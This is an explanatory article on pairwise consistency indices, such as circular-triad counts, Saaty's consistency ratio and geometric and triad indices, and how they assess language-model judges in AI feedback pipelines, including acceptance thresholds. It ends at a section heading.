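# What pairwise consistency indices can and cannot tell overseers about judge quality

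## What is a pairwise consistency index, and why apply one to AI judges?

A pairwise consistency index measures how much a set of comparisons, each between two items, contradicts itself. Statisticians built the first one in 1940 to check human judges. Developers now compute the same index and similar ones for language models that grade other models' output.

Suppose a developer has three answers to one question, A, B and C, and asks a language model to pick the better answer in each pair. The model picks A over B, B over C, and C over A. Each verdict may look reasonable alone, but no ranking fits all three, because whichever answer is ranked first has lost to one of the others. This loop is called a circular triad. The judge is the person or model that picks the better of two items, and the overseer is whoever has to decide whether to rely on the judge's verdicts.

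Loops of this kind do occur. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had two OpenAI models judge answers to the instructions in AlpacaEval, a popular benchmark. They took the answering models three at a time and checked for transitivity, the property that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. With GPT-4-Turbo as judge, the verdicts broke transitivity on about 4 percent of instructions when the three answering models differed clearly in ability, and on about 8.5 percent when all three were close. With the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo, the figure was 21 to 23 percent regardless of the difference in ability. Both judges are several generations old, so these rates are not a reliable guide to current ones.

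### Comparing in pairs

Most judges find it easier to compare two things than ten. Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, came to the subject through taste and smell testing, where small sets of samples keep a judge's senses from tiring as much. Saaty, in *How to Make a Decision*, recommended comparing two elements on a single property and ignoring everything else. Language models are also fragile when they rank many cases at once, because their output shifts with the order of presentation, the length of the list and the wording of the prompt, as Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can LLMs Rank?*. According to *Who can we trust?* (2026), pairwise verdicts from language models also tend to be steadier than absolute scores and closer to human judgment.

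The British statistician Maurice Kendall gave a different reason for comparing items in pairs. A ranking that puts A above B and B above C must also put A above C, even if the judge would prefer C when comparing only those two. Paired comparison lets the judge record that preference. Kendall wrote that "preference" may mix several factors at once, and that one purpose of paired comparison is to reveal such effects.

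When a judge has compared every pair of items and named exactly one winner each time, the results form a tournament. A tournament of ten items has 45 pairs and 120 triples. The cycle rate, r, is the share of triples that are circular triads. The coefficient of consistency, ζ, rescales the number of circular triads so that 1 means there are none and 0 means there are as many as possible in a tournament of that size.

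Some judges estimate how many times better one item is than another instead of only picking a winner. Their estimates fill a comparison matrix, a table with one such ratio for every pair. An overseer can check these ratios for ratio consistency, a stricter standard than transitivity, which is all an overseer can check when a judge returns only winners. Ratio consistency means that, for every three items, the ratio of first to second times the ratio of second to third equals the ratio of first to third. *A survey of inconsistency indices for pairwise comparisons* (Brunelli, 2018) gives the example of an expert who rates the first item at 2 times the second and the second at 3 times the third, so the ratio of first to third should be 6. If the expert answers 4, ratio consistency fails but transitivity holds, since the order is still first, second, third. If the expert answers 1/5, both fail,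 because the third item now beats the first and the three form a circular triad.

Contradictions can arise only because the judge answers more questions than a ranking needs. Nine well-chosen ratios are enough to fix the weights of ten items, and the other 36 are redundant. Brunelli quotes the decision theorists Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa, who advised asking some of the redundant questions anyway, "fully expecting" the answers to clash. A consistency index uses the redundant answers to measure how much the judge's answers contradict each other.

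### From taste tests to language models

Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith published the circular-triad count and the coefficient ζ in *Biometrika* in 1940. Sensory testers began using their test and were still using it decades later, as Iida notes in a paper that adapts it to comparison matrices.

Operations research developed its own consistency index. Thomas Saaty wanted weights for decisions with many criteria, and *A Scaling Method for Priorities in Hierarchical Structures* (Saaty, 1977) set out the method that became the analytic hierarchy process. The decision-maker breaks a problem into levels, compares the items on each level in pairs on a scale from 1 to 9, and derives weights from the resulting matrix. Saaty did not expect people to be consistent, since "people's feelings do not conform to an exact formula", so he proposed an index of how far a matrix departs from ratio consistency.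 Dividing this index by the random index (RI), its average over randomly filled matrices of the same size, gives the consistency ratio (CR). Other researchers later proposed alternatives. Brunelli tabulates sixteen indices and reports that Saaty's ratio has dominated for forty years, "essentially for historical reasons".

The third wave came in the 2020s, when developers began using language models as judges on a large scale. Most of the new work counts loops, as Kendall and Babington Smith did, and some also measures how far the judge's win probabilities depart from those of a transitive judge. Pokharel and colleagues applied ζ itself to three small open-weight models that ranked homeless households for housing and emergency patients for treatment.

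### Inside an AI feedback pipeline

An AI feedback pipeline uses a model's verdicts to train, select or rank other models. The first step is to collect responses. For a leaderboard, as *ELSPR* (2025) describes, the developer asks many models the same set of questions. For training, the responses usually come from a single model that answers the same prompt several times.

Next the judge sees two responses to the same prompt and picks one. Careful developers ask twice, swapping the order the second time, because language models often favour a response for being first or for being second. Xu and colleagues averaged the results from the two orders.

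The verdicts can then be used to rank or train models. Many leaderboards compare every model with one fixed baseline model and score it by its win rate against that baseline. In training, developers commonly use the verdicts in one of two ways. They can store them as preference data, which consists of pairs with a preferred and a rejected response, and fit a reward model, a second model that scores any response. Or they can compute rewards directly from the verdicts. In one set-up in *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026), the judge compares every pair among n responses in both orders, so each response takes part in 2(n − 1) comparisons, and its reward is its average score across them.

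An AI judge's comparisons are used to train a model to produce what the judge prefers, or to rank models so that somebody can choose one. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2023) describes an early case of such training, in which an AI used written principles to pick the more harmless of the candidate outputs, and no human data on harmlessness was used. In Anthropic's later *Claude's new constitution*, Claude itself ranks possible responses, and those rankings can be used to train future versions.

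Loops do not stop such a pipeline, because whatever method combines the verdicts will still produce a ranking or a reward from contradictory data. But the method has to break each loop somewhere, and Pokharel and colleagues observe that the more loops it breaks, the more the result depends on how it breaks them. Xu and colleagues saw a related effect on their leaderboard, where changing the baseline model changed the order of the models.

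### What an index offers, and what it costs

The obvious way to check a judge is to compare its verdicts with reference verdicts, which the overseer trusts on independent grounds, such as an expert's decision or an answer that a computer can verify. Reference verdicts are expensive, and developers use AI judges largely to avoid that expense. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (Gupta and Kumar, 2026) notes that a single call to a model can replace a crowd-sourced annotation process. Reference verdicts are therefore likely to be scarce where AI judges are most useful. Once a full tournament exists, an overseer can compute the consistency index ζ from the judge's existing verdicts, without reference verdicts or further comparisons.

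The index does require a full tournament, though. A leaderboard that compares every model only with one baseline contains no closed triples, so a loop cannot appear in it, however erratic the judge is. *Think Before You Score* (2026), on reward models for image generation, notes that comparing every pair in a group of G outputs takes G(G − 1)/2 evaluations. For 16 outputs, that means 120 evaluations, or 240 if each pair is judged in both orders. Partly for this reason, the paper's method scores outputs one at a time during training and keeps pairwise preferences for building the reward model. An overseer can limit the number of comparisons by running a full tournament on a sample. Pokharel and colleagues used 30 cases, which takes 435 comparisons per judge.

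A single average also hides how much consistency varies between documents. Gupta and Kumar had four language models compare eight machine-written summaries of each of 30 documents on four criteria, asking about every pair three times, for 40,320 calls in all. On coherence, the average cycle rate ranged from 0.8 to 4.1 percent depending on the judge. But between a third and two thirds of the documents, depending on judge and criterion, had at least one cycle. On the worst document for coherence, 17 of the 56 triples were circular.

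### Strengths, reliability and validity

Most pipelines use the Bradley-Terry model to turn verdicts into scores. The model gives each item a positive worth, and the probability that an item beats another is its own worth divided by the sum of both worths. An item's strength is the logarithm of its worth, so the probability depends only on the difference between the two strengths. Ernst Zermelo proposed the same formula for chess in 1929, before Bradley and Milton Terry arrived at it in 1952. Bradley fits the model to 372 comparisons from a taste test of four versions of a product. The second version gets a worth of 0.519 and the first 0.108, so the model predicts that tasters will choose the second over the first 83 percent of the time. They did so in 112 of 140 trials, or 80 percent. *IRPM* (2026) notes that developers commonly use the model to train reward models. The model assumes that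 every item has a strength on a single scale, but it allows loops in the verdicts because the weaker item sometimes wins.

Reliability is the degree to which a judge agrees with itself, either within one run or across several. Pokharel and colleagues separate the two with an imaginary method that shuffles the items at random and then answers every question according to the shuffled order. Each run is free of loops, but two runs agree no more than they would by chance. The method therefore has perfect consistency within a run but no run-to-run stability, which is the agreement between rankings from repeated, independent runs. Validity is the degree to which the verdicts track the quality at issue. Saaty could test it directly in one exercise, which involved judging how much farther one city is from Philadelphia than another. The weights derived from those judgments put Tokyo at 0.397 of the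 summed distances of six cities, when its true share was 0.361. Few pipelines have known true values to check against. Saaty called consistency necessary but not sufficient for good data, and warned in the 1977 paper that even with good consistency "the correspondence of the judgments to reality may be poor".

### Three questions behind one number

A consistency index measures how far a judge's comparison matrix departs from perfect consistency. Grzybowski (2015), in *New results on inconsistency indices*, argues that people who read the index as a grade for the judge confuse this with two other things. One is how trustworthy the judge is, which depends on how many errors the judge makes and how large they are. The other is how useful the matrix is for estimating the true weights of the items, which is what matters for most decisions.

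The three don't always improve together, as a small example shows. Four items have true weights of 0.46, 0.25, 0.19 and 0.10. A judge fills in a matrix and gets three of the six ratios wrong. Saaty's method then yields weights that are off by 15.7 percent on average, and it wrongly puts the third item slightly above the second. If the judge makes a fourth mistake and overstates the ratio of the second item to the third as 1.94 instead of 1.32, the average error drops to 10.6 percent and the order is correct.

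The new error happens to shift the estimate in the opposite direction from the old ones, so the estimate improved. The judge still did worse by the first two standards, because it made more errors and the matrix is further from ratio consistency. The judge recorded a ratio of 2.6 between the second and fourth items, but the ratio implied by their comparisons with the third item is now about 8.1, up from 5.5. A cycle count would not detect these changes, since every ratio in both matrices favours the better item and neither matrix contains a circular triad.

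One contrived matrix cannot establish how often this happens, but it does show that the link between consistency and good estimates is not logically necessary. For an AI judge, the three questions become how many triples form loops, how often the judge picks the worse response, and how close the resulting ranking or reward comes to the true one. Counting loops answers only the first. Grzybowski found that earlier work had either examined only the judge's consistency or assumed its connection with good estimates, and then tested that connection by simulation.

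## How are the main indices calculated?

In a comparison matrix, the entry a_ij is how many times better the judge says item i is than item j, so a_ji = 1/a_ij. The matrix is ratio consistent if a_ik = a_ij × a_jk for every three items i, j and k, or equivalently, if some set of weights w reproduces every entry as w_i/w_j. Saaty's scale of 1 to 9 and its reciprocals allow 24,137,569 different four-item matrices, and only 343 of them are consistent, according to *Size independence of consistency index for pairwise comparison matrices in analytic hierarchy process* (2026).

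### Saaty's index and the consistency ratio

Saaty's method looks for weights that the matrix only rescales. Multiply each entry in row i by the weight of the item in its column, and add up the row. With the right weights, every row total is the same multiple of that row's own weight, and this multiple is called λmax. In a consistent matrix each product is (w_i/w_j) × w_j = w_i, so a row of n entries adds up to n × w_i and λmax equals n. In any other matrix λmax is larger than n. Saaty's index is the excess, scaled by size:

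CI = (λmax − n)/(n − 1)

Brunelli gives an equivalent formula that is easier to interpret. CI is the average of a_ij × w_j/w_i − 1 over all pairs, counting each pair in both directions. Suppose the weights make one item 4 times as good as another, but the judge said 6 times. The pair contributes 6/4 − 1 = 0.5 in one direction and 4/6 − 1 = −0.33 in the other, for a total of 0.17. The two parts cancel only when the judge's ratio matches the weights, because a positive number and its reciprocal add up to more than 2 unless both are 1.

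The consistency ratio is then CR = CI/RI. For three items the random index RI is about 0.58, so a matrix with a CI of 0.29 is half as inconsistent as an average random one. Saaty's usual limit for CR is 0.1. The names are confusing, since a higher "consistency index" means less consistency. *Theoretical properties of the eigenvector method* (2026) prefers "inconsistency index" because a matrix is either consistent or not.

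### Three items, with and without a loop

With three items the whole calculation fits on one line. Let t = a13/(a12 × a23), the judge's direct ratio of first to third divided by the ratio that the other two comparisons imply. Consistency means t = 1. For three items, Saaty's weights are proportional to the cube root of the product of each row, and putting them into the row totals gives

λmax = 1 + t^(1/3) + t^(−1/3)

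Suppose a judge rates the first item at 5 times the second, the second at 5 times the third, and the first at only 2 times the third. Then t = 2/25 = 0.08, λmax = 1 + 0.431 + 2.321 = 3.752, CI = 0.376 and CR is about 0.65. The ratios are highly inconsistent, but the preferences contain no loop because all three comparisons fit the order first, second, third.

Another judge answers 2, 2 and 1/2. Then t = 0.5/4 = 0.125, λmax = 1 + 0.5 + 2 = 3.5, CI = 0.25 and CR is about 0.43. These verdicts form a loop, since the first item beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first. Saaty's method gives all three items the same weight. The earlier judge, whose verdicts put the items in a clear order, still gets a worse score than this one.

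This happens because t measures only the size of the gap between the direct and the implied ratio, not whether the direct ratio has crossed 1, which would reverse the verdict. If the ratios are close to 1, a loop raises CR very little. For example, 1.1, 1.1 and 1/1.1 give a CR of 0.008. On Saaty's whole-number scale, the mildest strict loop is 2, 2 and 1/2, so a three-item loop always fails the 0.1 limit. This is only because the scale is coarse, and loops can pass with finer ratios or more items.

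### The geometric consistency index

The main alternative to Saaty's weights is the geometric mean method, which makes each item's weight proportional to the nth root of the product of its row. Crawford and Williams justified it in 1985 with a model of error, in which each ratio is the true one multiplied by a random factor. The logarithm of that factor has mean zero and the same variance for every pair. They proposed the estimated variance as a measure of inconsistency, and *The geometric consistency index* formalised it:

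GCI = 2/((n − 1)(n − 2)) × the sum of ln²(a_ij × w_j/w_i) over all pairs

Each term is the squared difference between the logarithms of the judge's ratio and the fitted ratio. There are n(n − 1)/2 comparisons, and fitting the weights uses n − 1 of them. The formula divides by the number of redundant comparisons that remain, (n − 1)(n − 2)/2.

For three items the formula simplifies to (ln t)²/3. The judge who answered 5, 5 and 2 scores 2.13, and the judge who answered 2, 2 and 1/2 scores 1.44, the same order as under CR. But these scores are in squared log units, so they can be converted into a typical error in each ratio. The square root of 2.13 is 1.46, which corresponds to an error of a factor of about 4.3, against about 3.3 for the other judge. This estimate is very rough with only one redundant comparison, but it improves as the matrix grows.

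### The worst triad and the average triad

Koczkodaj's index, K, needs no weights. Each triple of items (a triad) has a value equal to the smaller of |1 − t| and |1 − 1/t|, where t is computed as above. K is the largest of these values in the matrix. It is 0 for a consistent matrix and always below 1. For the two three-item judges, K is 0.92 and 0.875.

The index K uses a ratio so that it measures an error relative to the size of the numbers. *A Geometric Framework for the Inconsistency in Pairwise Comparisons* (2016) illustrates this with the triads (1, 2, 1) and (10, 101, 10), in which the middle number should be the product of the outer two. Both middle numbers are off by 1, which is serious in the first triad but trivial in the second. K is 0.5 for the first and about 0.01 for the second.

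Grzybowski kept the triad formula and replaced the maximum with the mean over all triads. The resulting average triad index (ATI) equals K for three items. For larger matrices the two indices can differ greatly, especially when one judgment is bad and the rest are good.

An eight-item matrix shows how far K, which reflects only the worst triad, can differ from the average over all triads. Kwiesielewicz and van Uden devised the matrix, and Iida's *Ordinality Consistency Test about Items and Notation of a Pairwise Comparison Matrix in AHP* reproduces it. Three items share the top level, one is half as good, and four are a quarter as good. Of the 28 ratios, 27 fit these levels exactly. In the remaining one, the judge rates a bottom item twice as good as a top item, when the other answers imply that it is a quarter as good. That ratio is off by a factor of 8, which makes all six triads containing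 the pair inconsistent. K is therefore 1 − 1/8 = 0.875, the same as for the three-item loop. The other 50 triads are perfectly consistent, so the average is 6 × 0.875/56, or about 0.09.

Saaty's index for this matrix is 0.0725. With an RI of about 1.41 for eight items, CR is 0.05, half the usual limit. (Iida's table prints the bad ratio as 4, but the index given with it fits a ratio of 2. With 4, CR would be 0.105 and the matrix would narrowly fail.)

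A matrix can pass Saaty's test and still contain contradictory judgments, as Kwiesielewicz and Van-Uden showed in *Problem of inconsistent and contradictory judgements in pairwise comparison method in sense of AHP* (2002). They returned to the subject in *Inconsistent and contradictory judgements in pairwise comparison method in the analytic hierarchy process* (2004). In a simulation quoted in *On the Convergence of the Pairwise Comparisons Inconsistency Reduction Process* (2015), fewer matrices passed as their size increased, but those that did pass contained more and more contradictory judgments.

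### Counting loops in a tournament

When a judge only names winners, there are no ratios to multiply and the natural thing to count is circular triads. Checking every triple is unnecessary, because the number of wins per item is enough. A triple without a loop has exactly one item that beats the other two. An item with s wins plays that part in s(s − 1)/2 triples, one for each pair of items it beat. Subtracting all of these from the total number of triples leaves the loops:

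T = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − the sum of s(s − 1)/2 over all items

*Improving the Ordinal Inconsistency of Pairwise Comparison Matrices*, by Mikhailov and Siraj, includes a five-item matrix whose items win 3, 2, 2, 1 and 2 of their comparisons. There are 10 triples, and the sum is 3 + 1 + 1 + 0 + 1 = 6, so T = 10 − 6 = 4.

The number of loops is highest when wins are spread as evenly as possible among the items. If n is odd, every item can win exactly half of its comparisons, and the maximum is n(n² − 1)/24. An exact half is impossible when n is even, so the maximum is n(n² − 4)/24. There can be at most 5 loops among five items and 40 among ten.

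The cycle rate and the coefficient of consistency follow directly:

r = T/(n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6)  and  ζ = 1 − T/T_max

For the five-item matrix, r is 0.4 and ζ is 1 − 4/5 = 0.2, close to the bottom of the scale. Yet its CR is 0.083, so it passes Saaty's test. The loops raise CR only a little because no ratio is more extreme than 5/2. The weights from Saaty's method rank the items in an order that contradicts four of the ten judgments. Mikhailov and Siraj found that no set of weights contradicts fewer than two.

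For a fixed number of items n, the cycle rate r and ζ can each be calculated from the other. Pokharel and colleagues give the formula ζ = 1 − r × f, where f is 4(n − 2)/(n + 1) for odd n and 4(n − 1)/(n + 2) for even n. The factor f is 1 for three items, 3 for ten and 3.625 for thirty, and it approaches 4 as n grows. A cycle rate of 5 percent therefore gives a ζ of 0.85 with ten items but 0.82 with thirty. Overseers who compare judges on tournaments of different sizes should say which figure they are using.

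Calculating T requires a judgment on every pair, but r can be estimated from a sample. If the overseer picks pairs at random, the share of loops among the complete triples is an unbiased estimate of r, and multiplying it by f gives an estimate of ζ. Few triples are complete, though. When each pair has a 40 percent chance of selection, a triple has a 0.4³, or 6.4 percent, chance of being complete. With thirty items, that still leaves about 260 of the 4,060 triples.

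### Ties, and the measures used for language models

Kendall and Babington Smith did not allow ties. Language-model judges produce many of them, because developers often ask about each pair in both orders and record a tie when the two answers disagree. Kułakowski (2017), in *Inconsistency in the ordinal pairwise comparisons method with and without ties*, extends ζ to comparisons with ties. Two patterns are then contradictory besides the loop: A ties with B and B ties with C, but A is better than C; or A is better than B and B is better than C, but A ties with C.

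In a large tournament without ties, at most about a quarter of the triples can be loops. When ties are allowed, up to 81.25 percent of the triples can be contradictory. Kułakowski proved that the worst case splits the items into two equal groups, with a tie between every pair from different groups and as many loops as possible inside each group. The extended coefficient divides by this higher maximum. The eight-item matrix above contains only one strict loop, but the reversed judgment also creates five contradictions that involve ties. The maximum for eight items is 52, so the coefficient is 1 − 6/52, or 0.88.

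*TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) counts the same three patterns in verdicts from language models but reports a different share. Its non-transitivity ratio is the fraction of all groups of k responses that contain at least one contradictory triple. The paper reports the ratio for k = 4 and k = 5 because three responses gave too few triples to tell models apart. The same verdicts can give very different ratios depending on k. If five responses contain a single loop, one of the ten triples is contradictory, so the ratio is 10 percent for k = 3. Two of the five groups of four contain that triple, so the ratio is 40 percent for k = 4. The only group of five also contains it, so the ratio is 100 percent for k = 5.

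*ELSPR* counts responses instead of triples. It draws an arrow between every two responses, with a tie counting as an arrow in both directions, and looks for strongly connected components, which are groups in which a chain of verdicts leads from each member to every other and back again. The measure is the share of responses that belong to such a group, leaving out groups of one or two and groups in which everything is tied. In the paper's example, response E beats the other four, and A, B, C and D form a strongly connected component. The measure is 80 percent because four of the five responses are in that group, but only two of the ten triples are circular, as calculated from the win totals.

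The gap can be wider. If ten responses are in perfect order except that the last beats the first, that one verdict links all ten into a single group, so the *ELSPR* measure is 100 percent. Only 8 of the 120 triples are loops, a cycle rate of 6.7 percent. The 68 percent that *ELSPR* reports for the model Qwen2.5-Max is its group-based measure, not the share of the judge's triples that are loops. A cycle rate that high is impossible in any tournament of more than three items.

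*ELSPR* adds a second measure, structural entropy, which reflects both the size of the loop-linked groups and how tangled they are. The calculation treats each group as a community, uses the number of verdicts pointing at each response to compute the uncertainty within and between communities, and divides the result by the logarithm of the number of responses. A clean ranking scores 0, and a single three-item loop scores 1.

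### How far the indices agree

Several of the sixteen indices in Brunelli's survey turned out to be closely related to other indices. The geometric consistency index is proportional to one that Fedrizzi and Giove proposed separately. An index built from a coefficient of the matrix's characteristic polynomial is proportional to one by Peláez and Lamata. Two more have similarly close counterparts. With only three items, CI and K always rank matrices in the same order because, as the formulas above show, both depend on t alone and rise as t moves away from 1 in either direction.

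For larger matrices, Brunelli tested whether the indices rank matrices alike. He started with consistent matrices of six items and multiplied every ratio by independent random noise, typically a factor of about 1.5. Many indices ranked the resulting matrices similarly, with rank correlations above 0.9 or even 0.95, but a few ranked them differently. Brunelli suggests that a careful analyst might use two dissimilar indices to get separate evidence, and adds that an index is not defective just because it differs from the others.

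High correlations under that kind of noise say little about matrices whose errors sit in one place. The four matrices in this section make the point:

| Matrix | CR | GCI | Worst triad (K) | Average triad (ATI) | Strict loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three items: 5, 5, 2 | 0.65 | 2.13 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0 of 1 |
| Three items: 2, 2, 1/2 | 0.43 | 1.44 | 0.875 | 0.875 | 1 of 1 |
| Five items, mild ratios | 0.083 | 0.30 | 0.775 | 0.52 | 4 of 10 |
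| Eight items, one reversed judgment | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.875 | 0.09 | 1 of 56 |

The eight-item matrix has the best CR, GCI and ATI of the four. The five-item matrix has the best K, although 40 percent of its triples are loops. Its four loops have its four highest triad values, so the judge could have found them by checking the triples with the highest values first. Loops don't always have the highest values, though. The highest triad value of all is in the top row and belongs to a triple that isn't a loop.

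Researchers have tried to settle which index is right by proposing axioms, properties that any sound index should have. Brunelli and Fedrizzi proposed five and found that they ruled out many existing indices, and later papers added three more. Koczkodaj and Szwarc independently proposed a different set, which K satisfies. According to Brunelli, the main remaining disagreement is whether an index should score the whole matrix by its worst triad or may use an average. Of the sixteen indices he considers, only K and one by Kułakowski use the worst case. Kułakowski's index takes the largest gap between a judge's ratio and the fitted weights.

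The argument for using the worst triad is that averaging hides gross errors, especially in large matrices. One bad ratio affects a share of 6/(n(n − 1)) of the triads, which is 11 percent for eight items but 0.7 percent for thirty, and it can still put the wrong item first. But K has the same value whether a judge made one mistake or every triad is as bad as the worst one.

Brunelli's commentary *Recent advances on inconsistency indices for pairwise comparisons* (2015) raises a further objection to the axioms of Koczkodaj and Szwarc, which is that making one triad worse can make others better. With n items, every comparison belongs to n − 2 triads. Suppose a judge rates one item at 2 times another. The comparisons through a third item also imply 2, but those through a fourth and a fifth imply 4. Changing the answer to 4 makes one consistent triad inconsistent and two inconsistent triads consistent.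 It is hard to see why that change should have to make the index worse.

The axioms do not settle whether to use the worst triad or an average, because the two sides use the index for different purposes. The worst triad is better for finding the answer that a judge should reconsider, but an average better describes how a judge behaves over thousands of verdicts, since the worst of so many triads is almost certain to be bad. The choice hardly arises when verdicts only name a winner and ties are not allowed. Each triad then either forms a loop or does not, so a worst-triad score would reach its maximum at the first loop and stay there.

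## Where do acceptance thresholds come from, and do they carry over to AI judges?

The best-known threshold for ratio judgments is Saaty's limit of 0.1 for the consistency ratio, CR = CI/RI. If CR is higher, the usual advice is to revise the comparisons.

Saaty began with a much looser test. Early in the 1977 paper, he treated inconsistency as a possibility only when CI was above 2. Vargas (2001), in *Probabilistic Considerations of the Consistency Index in Reciprocal Matrices*, simulated 100,000 random matrices of each size, and more than 99 percent of the ten-item ones would have passed that test. Saaty introduced the limit of 0.1 in his 1980 book, then lowered it in 1994 to 0.05 for three items and 0.08 for four.

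### A comparison with random numbers

The random index, RI, is the average CI of many randomly generated matrices. Each has random draws from the 17 values on Saaty's scale in its upper half and the matching reciprocals in its lower half. *Inconsistency thresholds for incomplete pairwise comparison matrices* (Ágoston and Csató, 2021) gives an RI of 0.884 for four items, 1.249 for six and 1.486 for ten.

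Published values differ. Saaty used 500 matrices in 1977, and later researchers used 100,000 or more. Vargas's averages are about 6 percent below those of Ágoston and Csató at every size from four to ten items, far more than sampling error can explain.

For three items, RI can be calculated exactly, without a simulation. The formula in the last section was λmax = 1 + t^(1/3) + t^(−1/3), where t combines three independent draws. If m is the average cube root of the 17 values, both powers of t average m³, so RI = m³ − 1. Since m is 1.1509, RI is 0.524. The last section's examples used 0.58, a common figure in older tables, which is too high. Vargas's 0.494 is too low. With the exact value, the loop 2, 2 and 1/2 has a CR of 0.48 instead of 0.43. Such differences affect whether a matrix passes only when its CR is near the limit. For example, a four-item matrix with a CI of 0.085 passes with Ágoston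 and Csató's RI (CR = 0.096) but fails with Vargas's (CR = 0.103).

These calculations don't use the items' true weights. CR compares a judge's answers with random ones, and a low value means the judge's answers fit together much better than random answers would. Saaty wrote in 1977 that better consistency only means that the ratios are "closer to being logically related than to being randomly chosen".

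### Why a tenth?

According to Comparion's *Inconsistency Ratio*, a help page for decision software, Saaty thought people should be about ten times more consistent than inconsistent. Decision Lens' *What is the impact of inconsistency* argues that a stricter limit, such as 1 percent, would trivialise inconsistency, which people need if new knowledge is to change their preferences. Saaty (2001) adds in *Decision-Making with the AHP* that once a matrix is nearly consistent, it is hard to tell which judgments to change, and forcing them to be consistent can distort the weights.

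These reasons support allowing some inconsistency but not much, and they would justify a limit of 0.05 or 0.2 about as well as 0.1. With three items, a limit of 0.1 lets the judge's direct ratio differ from the ratio implied by the other two comparisons by a factor of up to 2.6. The later limit of 0.05 allows a factor of about 2, and neither factor is obviously the right one.

Vargas tried to prove the 0.1 limit on CR for three-item matrices by showing that CR stays just below 0.1 when the arithmetic and geometric means of the rows of a rescaled matrix agree within 10 percent. Chen, Chu and Lin (2002), in *On Vargas's Proof of Consistency Test for 3 x 3 Comparison Matrices*, replaced the 10 percent with an arbitrary limit and found that the same argument works for any limit above about 0.081, so it would justify 0.2 or 0.5 just as well as 0.1.

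### How the limit behaves as matrices grow

Larger random matrices are much less likely to pass. Vargas found that 22 percent of random three-item matrices had a CR below 0.1, but only 0.3 percent of five-item matrices and none with eight or more items did.

Real judges do not answer at random, so Bose (2025), in *Classifying Inconsistency in AHP Pairwise Comparison Matrices Using Machine Learning*, simulated matrices closer to what people produce. Each simulated judge starts from true weights and answers every question by picking at random from the five whole numbers nearest to the true ratio. The table compares Bose's pass rates with Vargas's results for random matrices.

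| Items | RI | Random matrices with CR below 0.1 | CR that 5% of random matrices fall below | Human-like matrices that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.52 | 22.4% | 0.004 | not simulated |
| 4 | 0.88 | 3.6% | 0.125 | 28.1% |
| 5 | 1.11 | 0.3% | 0.275 | 20.2% |
| 6 | 1.25 | 0.01% | 0.432 | 12.6% |
| 8 | 1.40 | none in 100,000 | 0.642 | 4.1% |
| 10 | 1.49 | none in 100,000 | 0.751 | 1.1% |

A pass on three items is weak evidence about a judge, because more than a fifth of random matrices pass. A fail on eight items is also hard to interpret. Vargas gives an eight-item matrix with a CR of 0.379. Fewer than 1 percent of random matrices score that low, so the judge was almost certainly not guessing, yet the matrix fails the 10 percent rule by a wide margin. Vargas accepts this and says that the rule is not a test for randomness.

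Bose concludes that the limit is unrealistic for large matrices, and many critics agree that it gets stricter with size. The geometric index, GCI, suggests instead that chance affects the result less in larger matrices. GCI estimates the variance of a judge's errors, and for small errors CI is about (n − 2)/(2n) times GCI. After dividing by RI, a judge with the same typical error has nearly the same average CR with four items as with ten, but the CR varies less from matrix to matrix with ten. A CR of 0.1 corresponds to a typical error of a factor of about 1.8 in each ratio. A judge with larger errors can still pass a small matrix by luck, but is less likely to pass a large one. Bose's judges are very noisy (where the true ratio is 1.2, they are equally likely to answer 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5), so they fail more often as the matrix grows, while a judge whose typical error is below a factor of 1.8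 would pass more often.

Bose also reports that CR classifies only 50 percent of matrices correctly, against 97 percent for a new method based on reversed preferences. But the "correct" labels come from an algorithm that sorted the matrices into two groups by the same reversals, so the comparison shows that the new method can reproduce its own labels and is little evidence of which matrices give good weights.

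### How the scale affects the result

Saaty's scale stops at 9, so even a judge who knows the true weights of the items can be inconsistent. Ágoston and Csató give a set of four answers that fits items with true weights of 36, 8, 4 and 1. The ratios 9, 2, 8 and 4 are on the scale, but the other two are not. The ratio of the first item to the last is 36, so the judge has to say 9, and the ratio of the first to the second is 4.5, which the judge has to round. The matrix passes if the judge rounds down to 4 (CR = 0.087) and fails if the judge rounds up to 5 (CR = 0.102).

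Garuti (2018) answers this kind of objection in *Reflections on Common Misunderstanding When Using AHP*. Saaty's method only allows comparisons between items within one order of magnitude, because people judge larger ratios badly, so items as far apart as 36 and 1 should not be in the same matrix. That is sensible advice for somebody designing a decision problem, but it assumes the designer already roughly knows the weights.

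RI also depends on the scale. For three items, the formula above gives 0.524 on a scale from 1 to 9 but only 0.252 on a scale from 1 to 5. Suppose a judge rates the first item at 2 times the second, the second at 2 times the third, and the first at 2 times the third. The same ratings give a CR of 0.05 on the longer scale and 0.11 on the shorter one, because random ratings drawn from the shorter scale are less inconsistent on average.

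### How inconsistent people are

*Analysis of pairwise comparison matrices*, by Bozóki, Dezső and colleagues, reports an experiment at Corvinus University of Budapest in which 227 students each filled in two matrices. They compared countries on an imaginary map by area in one, and summer houses by how much they liked them in the other. Each student compared four, six or eight items. The average CR for four, six and eight items was 0.091, 0.103 and 0.126 for the houses, and 0.007, 0.008 and 0.014 for the maps. The order of the questions made no detectable difference.

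Random matrices average 1 by definition, so people are far from random even on a matter of taste. The roughly tenfold gap between the two tasks matters more for thresholds. The same students did both, so the gap comes from the questions, not the respondents. A limit of 0.1 is very lenient for the maps but close to the average for the houses.

The evidence is mixed on whether CR rises with the number of items compared. Mazurek and Perzina (2017), in *On the Inconsistency of Pairwise Comparisons*, asked people who knew Saaty's method to compare between three and seven objects, and found that the number of objects had no effect on CR. Only 3 percent of the matrices were fully consistent, and 36 percent had a CR above 0.1. CR should stay flat if people make errors of the same size however many comparisons they face. The rise among the Budapest students suggests that their errors grew, from a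 factor of roughly 1.8 to roughly 2.0 for the houses. Fatigue is one possible reason, since eight items take 28 comparisons and four take only 6.

### Thresholds for other indices and for missing answers

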